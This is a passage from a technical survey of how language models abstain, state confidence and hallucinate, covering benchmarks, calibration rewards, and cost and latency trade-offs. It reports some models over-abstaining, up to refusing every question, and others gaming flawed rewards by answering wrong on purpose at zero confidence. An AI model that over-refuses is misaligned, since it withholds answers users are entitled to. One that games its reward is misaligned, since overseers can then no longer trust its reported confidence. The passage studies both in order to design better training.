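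There is also good evidence that developers can reverse the damage. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model that abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. A two-sentence instruction to answer if it could and abstain if the question was unanswerable raised this to 75% and hardly affected its answers to other questions. Brief further training raised it to 86% without any instruction, though the model then wrongly abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions.

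The newer work therefore supports the original result but narrows it. Reasoning training that rewards only correct answers tends to make models worse at abstaining, but reasoning itself doesn't have to. Most of these tests also concern missing details and unfamiliar premises, so they provide less evidence about how a model behaves when it doesn't know a fact, which is the subject of AA-Omniscience.

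### AA-Omniscience in 2025 and 2026

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search or other tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. The two main measures are

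net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The second formula gives the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers, not the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%.

In the table, "derived" marks figures calculated from other published ones. The first five models were tested on the original version of the test and the last two on version 1.1, from late 2026.

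| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 (derived) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 (derived) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 53% (derived) | about 85% (derived) | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% (derived) | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at most about 66% (derived) | 4% | at most 64 |

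At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, given as both 28% and 26% in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Haiku still gave more wrong answers than right ones because its accuracy was so low. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a net score of 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining.

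Scores then rose quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the rise in scores.

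Fable 5.2's lead comes more from knowledge than from restraint. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it got about 12% of questions wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower rate a year earlier, at 48%. But each rate covers only the questions that model didn't get right, so the comparison doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is worse at recognising its limits. The questions a very knowledgeable model gets wrong or declines may be those where a false answer looks especially plausible.

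Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's figure. It must also have answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, because no other model scored above 64, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would pass that score if its accuracy were much above 66%. Gemini 4 Argon also has a rate of 4% at its high reasoning setting, so a model can reason well and still decline to answer.

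However, a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The next lowest on the leaderboard, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards. A model with that rate must decline or only partly answer more than half of the questions unless it gets at least 46% of them right. The most accurate models at launch got only 39% right on an easier set, so LFM3-1.7B almost certainly gets its low rate by declining most questions. If it knew 5% of the answers, it would answer about 8% of the questions wrong and leave the other 87% unanswered or partly answered. Its net score would be about −3, slightly worse than if it never answered.

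### The cost of declining too often

Every unnecessary abstention withholds an answer the user could have had, and may send them to a less reliable source. Training a model to abstain can make this a serious problem. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The trade-off between answering and abstaining was about the same for it and two similar models as for other models.

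Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average.

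Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining when the right option is present as false abstention. That seems harsh when a model can't identify the answer, since declining is then the honest choice. Such a model also can't detect that the right option is missing, which could partly explain the small increase. The combined score has a similar weakness. It credits right answers when one is available and abstentions when none is, and the two conditions are equally common, so a model that always abstained would score 50%. ChatGPT Astra scored highest of the eight, at 54%.

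### Why one penalty can't suit everyone

AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A user who can easily check answers may want more guesses. Artificial Analysis said in its launch announcement that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new software. A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works.

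As with Systems A and B, which model ranks first can depend on the penalty. Suppose Model C has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gets 1.6% of questions wrong. The table compares it with Fable 5.2, whose derived share of wrong answers is 12%.

| Points lost for a mistake | Fable 5.2 | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | −29 | 46 |

Fable 5.2 is the better choice if the harm from a mistake is less than about 1.8 times the benefit of a right answer, and Model C is better above that.

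Artificial Analysis uses a different trade-off in its overall Intelligence Index than in the net score. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Out of a possible 15 points, Fable 5.2 would earn about 10.0 and Model C 10.8, which reverses their order on the net score. A model that declined every question would earn 5 points because it would never be wrong.

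A good argument for including a single penalty for wrong answers in rankings is that a leaderboard has to put models in some order, and a published penalty of one point is better than the penalty of zero implied by accuracy. But this doesn't settle how a product should behave. Arora and colleagues let the user decide by training one model at five levels of caution, which a line in the prompt selects. The lines range from an instruction to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer to one that asks for care and no guessing, so a careful user and a hurried one could share the same model.

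A system can also leave the decision to the user by giving its best answer and its confidence in it, so that nobody has to set a penalty for mistakes in advance. This works only if the confidence is informative and the user pays attention to it. Software that passes answers straight to another program needs a fixed confidence threshold instead, and whoever builds it has to decide how serious a mistake would be.

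## Training models to state uncertainty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual way of training models to reason, does nothing to make their stated confidence informative. A model typically makes several attempts at a question, and a program gives each right answer a 1 and anything else a 0. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

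Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Three attempts are right, four are wrong and one is "I don't know", so the average reward is 0.375. Each right answer scores 0.625 above the average and each wrong answer 0.375 below, however confident the model was. The abstention also scores 0.375 below, so training discourages it as strongly as a wrong answer. If none of the eight attempts is right, they all score the average, and the model learns nothing from them, even though it should have declined the question.

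A reward that ignores stated confidence would not by itself change it, but in practice confidence tends to rise. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on maths problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. They offer a proof that the best solution puts all the probability on a single right response. This is slightly too strong, because any mixture of right responses earns the same reward, so RLVR allows a model to become this certain but doesn't require it.

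Overconfidence doesn't always show up in the expected calibration error (ECE). On HotpotQA, the multi-passage questions mentioned earlier, Damani and colleagues found that RLVR lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.53 to 0.37. The model was still nearly certain of everything, but it was now right 63% of the time instead of 40%, so its accuracy was closer to its confidence. On six unfamiliar datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On one of the six, CommonsenseQA, the model looked well calibrated only because its accuracy of about 90% happened to fall within the 85% to 100% confidence it always claimed.

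The damage also depends on how evaluators measure a model's confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, estimated it from how often a model's repeated answers had the same meaning. By this measure, RLVR raised average ECE over four datasets only from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model and from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model, and left a Qwen model's almost unchanged. RLVR may therefore harm a model's stated confidence more than it harms the link between the model's consistency and its accuracy.

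### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Many chatbots are also trained on human preferences, using a reward model that predicts how people would rate each answer. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the chatbot will learn to avoid hedging.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant. They gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", so that the scores depended on wording alone. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The model therefore penalised hedging, but it didn't reward emphasis. The preference datasets it was trained on had a weaker bias against hedging, with hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters may have rejected some of those texts for being wrong or uninformative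 rather than for hedging.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same response that differed only in stated confidence, with a score of 7 to 10 on one and 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the response was good or bad. When comparing two different responses, they picked the worse one much more often if it had the high confidence score than if no scores were attached.

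Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, neither of which needs an answer key. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. On school maths problems, it lowered one model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7, compared with ordinary preference training. The second removes the stated confidence before scoring the response, and then adds

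2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

High confidence now raises the reward for a better-than-average response and lowers it for a worse one. But the adjustment is linear in confidence, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model maximizes its expected reward by claiming 100% confidence when its response is expected to score above average and 0% when it is expected to score below.

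Reward models are still biased against expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained one. The paper's correction reduced the bias in every model tested. The datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions may also encourage them to sound confident. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted confident and hedging phrases in four of these datasets, and confident phrases were more common in three.

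### RLCR: correctness minus squared error

When a program can check the answers, developers can put the stated confidence into the reward itself. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its working, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10%, they earn 0.19 and −0.01.

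If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score on its own, the model does best when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, which is never better than the expected reward for an honest attempt.

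Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two-thirds of which lacked one or both of the key passages.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

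On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The model's confidence also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by AUROC, so it wasn't just stating its average success rate every time. On the unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's calibration error was less than half of RLVR's but still large.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Skipping it also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to RLVR's 92.

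The gains were smaller on Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.23 and an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for RLVR. This is consistent with the experiment described earlier, in which the same model, trained with a Brier reward, kept reusing a few confidence values.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem just as suitable. A right answer would earn 1 + ln(q) and a wrong one ln(1 − q). A model that states its true chance of being right then earns, on average,

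p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model gets a higher reward by answering incorrectly on purpose. The table gives the average reward for honest confidence under four schemes.

| Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and doubled Brier | Correctness and log loss | Brier alone |
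|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With log loss, deliberate failure earns a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. With a doubled Brier term, the cut-off is 50%. With the Brier score alone, a certain failure earns the same reward as a certain success, and an honest attempt at anything uncertain earns less than either.

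Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A reward gives no incentive for deliberate mistakes or false confidence if it meets these conditions:

- f′(c) / (1 − c) = −g′(c) / c, so that the gain from slightly higher confidence when right balances the loss when wrong exactly at the true probability
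- f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases
- as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one

RLCR only just meets the last condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. With the Brier term doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With log loss, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

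The conditions connect RLCR to the tests with stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. In these tests, a wrong answer at threshold t loses t/(1 − t) points. A model could be given the same question at every threshold, with a stated confidence of c treated as a decision to answer whenever the threshold is below c. Tan and colleagues prove that a weighted average of the resulting scores satisfies the conditions. A weight of 2(1 − t) reproduces RLCR's reward exactly, so RLCR gives more weight to lenient tests, which have low thresholds, than to strict ones. A developer more worried about confident mistakes could shift the weight towards high thresholds.

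Whether models find the loophole varies. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with five options in which the model could also give an invalid answer. With log loss, it learned to give the invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, which produced perfect calibration and no right answers. On HotpotQA, however, log loss still produced 59.5% accuracy. Tan and colleagues did find gaming on real questions when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA. Its accuracy depended on the reward and on how hard the questions were:

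| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled Brier term reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Both faulty rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on one maths dataset, but the doubled Brier term did hardly any harm on another. A model can earn a higher reward by exploiting a faulty reward function, but training does not always produce this behaviour.

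### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

RLCR has no trade-off between accuracy and calibration at its optimum, but other teams have measured one in training. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on maths problems. Training Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR instead of RLVR lowered its ECE from 0.40 to 0.22, but also lowered its accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. For a Llama model that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell more, from 59.5% to 52.1%, and ECE improved less, from 0.35 to 0.29.

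Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals pull training in conflicting directions:

1. The model is overconfident.
2. Its confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.
3. A step towards accuracy makes the right responses more likely, which raises average confidence.
4. A step towards calibration has to lower average confidence.

This can be true even if Damani and colleagues' theorem is correct, because the theorem is about where the reward is highest, not about the next training step from an overconfident model. A model that is right 40% of the time but states 95% confidence might, with more training, reach 60% accuracy at 60% confidence, improving both its accuracy and its calibration. But its first step towards higher accuracy might also raise its confidence to 96%, while the calibration term pushes confidence down. If these two effects interfere, training may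 stop well short of the optimum.

The argument is incomplete because it treats accuracy as fixed when it works out the calibration step, although higher accuracy also narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence. In the paper's own set-up, a small step towards accuracy raises accuracy at least as fast as average confidence. The goals therefore conflict over how confident the model should be, but not necessarily over how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. The paper's results on five maths benchmarks support this, as RLVR raised accuracy from 46.4% to 57.4% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372.

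RLCR may also lose accuracy because its reward for a right answer depends on the model's stated confidence. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer scores 2q more than a wrong one, whereas under RLVR it always scores 1 more. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, so a model that has learned to state 10% on hard problems may improve slowly on them.

Ma and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. On the AIME24 competition problems, RLCR got 32.8% right and RLVR 40.0%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. When both models had to state a confidence, RLCR also did worse on AIME25 but better on the three easier benchmarks. Over all five benchmarks, RLCR averaged 56.5%, while RLVR averaged 57.4% when it had to state a confidence and 60.4% when it didn't. Training for calibration therefore appears to lower accuracy by about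 one point or four, depending on the comparison.

The best evidence of interference comes from Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, which uses the correctness reward to adjust only the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward to adjust only the stated confidence. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation. Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the unsquared distance between the stated confidence and a target.

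Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation and got worse results than with RLCR. Applying a calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence kept accuracy at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and AUROC was 0.53. They suggest that learning both skills together may help each. But their version started from a model that had already finished RLVR, while DCPO trains both skills together, so the timing may matter more than the separation.

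How much accuracy falls also depends on the method. Lee and Lee have the model state a second confidence, this one in its reasoning, and they include it in the reward. This brought Qwen2.5-7B back to 56.5% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.18. The Llama model's accuracy recovered to 56.7%, still nearly three points below RLVR.

### Rewards for abstaining

A developer who only needs the model to say "I don't know" at the right moments can reward that directly. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability p of being right is above (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models this way on medical exam questions with four options. The table gives the percentages right, wrong and declined.

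| Reward for abstaining (r) | Break-even chance of being right | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with the option to abstain | – | 65 / 27 / 7 | 45 / 49 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At r = −0.5, neither model abstained, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options also earns −0.5 on average. At r = 0.3, Qwen answered 10.3% of questions incorrectly, down from 32.5% for the untrained model without an option to abstain. The share it answered correctly also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%.

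Compared with the untrained model that could already abstain, which is the fairer baseline, training reduced wrong answers by 17.0 points and right answers by 17.4, so the net score hardly changed. The training would benefit only users for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

Granite collapsed because its accuracy was low. Before training, it would have averaged a reward of about −0.06 per question by answering everything, compared with 0.3 by always abstaining. At that accuracy, a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones does best by never answering. Qwen could average 0.35 by answering everything, so it had a reason to keep answering. The same reward can therefore make one model more careful and lead a less accurate one to stop answering.

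Granite had the opposite problem on maths problems without answer options. It abstained on only 0.03% of them, and training can't reinforce a response that the model almost never gives. So Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After training by reward, it got 26% of the problems wrong instead of 50%, but it also got fewer right, 35% instead of 50%.

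Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) got a much better trade-off in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* with a method called Binary RAR. A second model compares each response with documents from the web. The reward is 0 if anything in the response contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise, so a right answer and an admission of ignorance both score 1. With this reward alone, a model could get the highest score by always abstaining. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevents this, because the smallest change that avoids errors is to keep the answers the model already gets right and abstain on the rest. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses.

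The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with answer options.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Declined | 8% | 55% | 1% | 28% |

Averaged over the two tests, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. On PopQA, right answers fell by about two percentage points and wrong answers by 44. When the researchers told the model to always guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before, so the training had not erased its knowledge of the facts. Only 40% of the PopQA answers it still gave were right, so a user would have to check them.

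A model also learns less from abstention training than from RLCR, since it learns only whether its chance of being right is above one threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then made it answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence. The model was as accurate as the one trained with RLCR, but its expected calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

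### New subjects and questions without an answer key

The open models in these training experiments mostly had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. A larger model may have better information about its own uncertainty, but training may also lead it to exploit a flaw in the reward sooner. Damani and colleagues expect gaming of the reward to depend on the model's size and the data.

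Results on new subjects are weaker even for these small models. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to questions that have only one right answer, so the confidences in the different answers should total no more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets. Training on one subject can also reduce accuracy on others. A variant trained on maths often worked out the right answer to questions on other subjects, then gave a seemingly random number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

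Yu and colleagues found that after RLCR, a model may state different confidences for the same answer. Their alternative infers confidence from how much several attempts at a question agree, instead of asking the model for a number. Training rewards right attempts for agreeing with the others and wrong attempts for disagreeing, so that agreement becomes a sign of being right. For a Llama model, this gave an average ECE of 0.108 over four datasets, compared with 0.163 for RLCR. The drawback is that a product has to generate several answers to each question to estimate the model's confidence.

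All the methods that reward correctness need someone to mark the answers first. Chen and colleagues relax this requirement by checking answers against web documents, which lets them train on longer responses. Their model averaged 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. But a false claim still gets the full reward if no retrieved document contradicts it, and no document can settle much of what people ask for, such as advice on a career or a legal strategy.

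Tan and colleagues leave open how a model should state its confidence when a question can't be answered. The model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with nearly 0% confidence and point out what is missing. Both replies express the same state of knowledge, so developers have to decide before training which one counts as right.

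## Latency and cost as design targets

A model that can state its confidence still has to work within a company's limits on time and money. Companies measure both time to first word, which is how long the user waits before any text appears, and total response time, which is how long the whole answer takes. If a reasoning model thinks for 20 seconds and then writes for 5, its time to first word is 20 seconds and its total response time is 25.

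Most chatbots show text as the model produces it, which shortens the time to first word without finishing the answer any sooner. But a check that needs the whole answer, such as comparing it with a second attempt, has to finish before the user sees anything. A team that targets time to first word therefore has a reason to leave such checks out.

Cost per query is the money spent on computation to answer one request. It depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. Cost per completed task is the total spent to get a correct result that someone has checked, including failed attempts and the checker's time, so it can rise even when cost per query falls.

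Suppose a company replaces a model that costs 2 cents per query and is right 90% of the time with one that costs half a cent and is right 70% of the time. An employee paid $30 an hour spends a minute (50 cents) checking each answer, and asks again if it is wrong. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a right, checked answer costs on average

(cost per query + cost of checking) / share right

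| | Original model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per query | 2 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Share right | 90% | 70% |
| Computation per right answer | 2.2 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Cost per right, checked answer | 57.8 cents | 72.1 cents |

The cost per query falls by 75%, but the cost of a checked result rises by 25%. The model with the lower price per query costs more overall whenever a check takes longer than about six seconds. Reliable confidence estimates would lower the cost of using either model, because the employee could skip checking answers that were almost certainly right.

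### Smaller and compressed models

A smaller model is usually faster and cheaper. It also tends to hold less factual knowledge, but it isn't always worse at abstaining when it lacks an answer. Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PhantomBench* from more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination. The table averages their published hallucination rates for invented terms and invented entities over four types of question.

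| Model | Parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 billion | 21% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 13% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 9% |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 7% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 22% |

In both families, the largest model did much worse than a mid-sized one. But some of the smaller models' advantage may come from a general reluctance to answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, which were among the best at abstaining on invented concepts, also abstained more often on common, real ones.

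A company can also compress a model it already has. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, and pruning deletes the parts that contribute least. Developers usually check that accuracy has hardly changed, but this check can miss a change in confidence. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 51% and 49% to two options before compression and 95% and 5% afterwards. The model's preferred answer is the same, but a system that abstains below 75% would withhold it before compression and give it afterwards.

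Researchers compressed eight models to about 4 bits per parameter and tested them on nine datasets. Depending on the compression method, expected calibration error (ECE) got worse in 58% to 67% of the 72 model-dataset combinations. Chance alone would make it worse in about half, so the lower figure is weak evidence of harm. The Brier score got worse in 78% to 86%, but some of that must reflect lost knowledge, since accuracy fell about as often.

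In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and examined the questions that a model got right before compression and wrong afterwards. The compressed models often kept moderate to high confidence in their new wrong answers, although this varied by model and method. Under severe compression, confidence sometimes collapsed along with accuracy and sometimes stayed high.

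Developers can repair some of this damage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends setting the abstention threshold by testing the compressed model, not the original. It found that errors then stayed within the chosen limit, but compression had more effect on coverage, the share of questions the model answers. With 4-bit compression, one model became less certain and so withheld more answers. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers successfully recalibrated compressed models.

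### Longer reasoning

Reasoning is often the largest part of the wait, and users pay for reasoning tokens they may never read. There is good evidence that some reasoning makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

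Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). When the researchers removed the passages in another model's reasoning where it considered alternatives or changed course, its ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" to make models continue after they had finished didn't reliably help.

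These results don't necessarily contradict AbstentionBench, where reasoning models abstained less than the models they came from. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence rating every time, whereas AbstentionBench tested whether models would point out a problem unprompted. A model that gives a confidence rating of 55% on request can still answer every question if the prompt doesn't ask for a rating.

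Further reasoning can help a model solve a physics problem, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. On GPQA's difficult science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, accuracy rose only slightly, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

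In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) argue formally that more computation by a fixed model can't add information about an arbitrary fact, but can change whether the model answers. They tested 14 models on factual questions without search. As gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005" and included invented details.

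Grok-3 mini moved in the opposite direction. Its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points, and in 93% of the cases where longer reasoning eliminated a wrong answer, the model declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

Raising reasoning effort can affect the same model differently in another test. Jung and Gonen found that raising gpt-oss-20b's effort from low to medium reduced its hallucination rate on invented concepts from about 49% to 36%, counting only the replies it finished. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues had told the model to answer only if it was sure, so it was already declining many questions at low effort.

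Evidence from maths is more favourable to long reasoning. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (*Is That Your Final Answer?*, 2025) gave two open models between 500 and 8,000 tokens to reason about each of 30 competition problems. Longer reasoning raised the models' confidence in their correct answers. When the models answered only if they were at least 95% confident, a larger token budget led them to answer more problems, but sometimes a smaller share of those answers was correct.

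With one point lost for each mistake, that 95% threshold greatly improved both models' scores. The models had similar accuracy when they answered everything, but one was clearly better at large budgets when they could abstain. The scores leave out the cost of reasoning, so they can't show when extra tokens stop being worth the money.

Newer models seem less sensitive to reasoning effort, at least in the tests below.

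| Model and test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, hallucination rate in a simulated grid world | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same test | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, share of cases where it rightly left code alone | 61.5% | 65.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, net score on AA-Omniscience | 64 | 67 |

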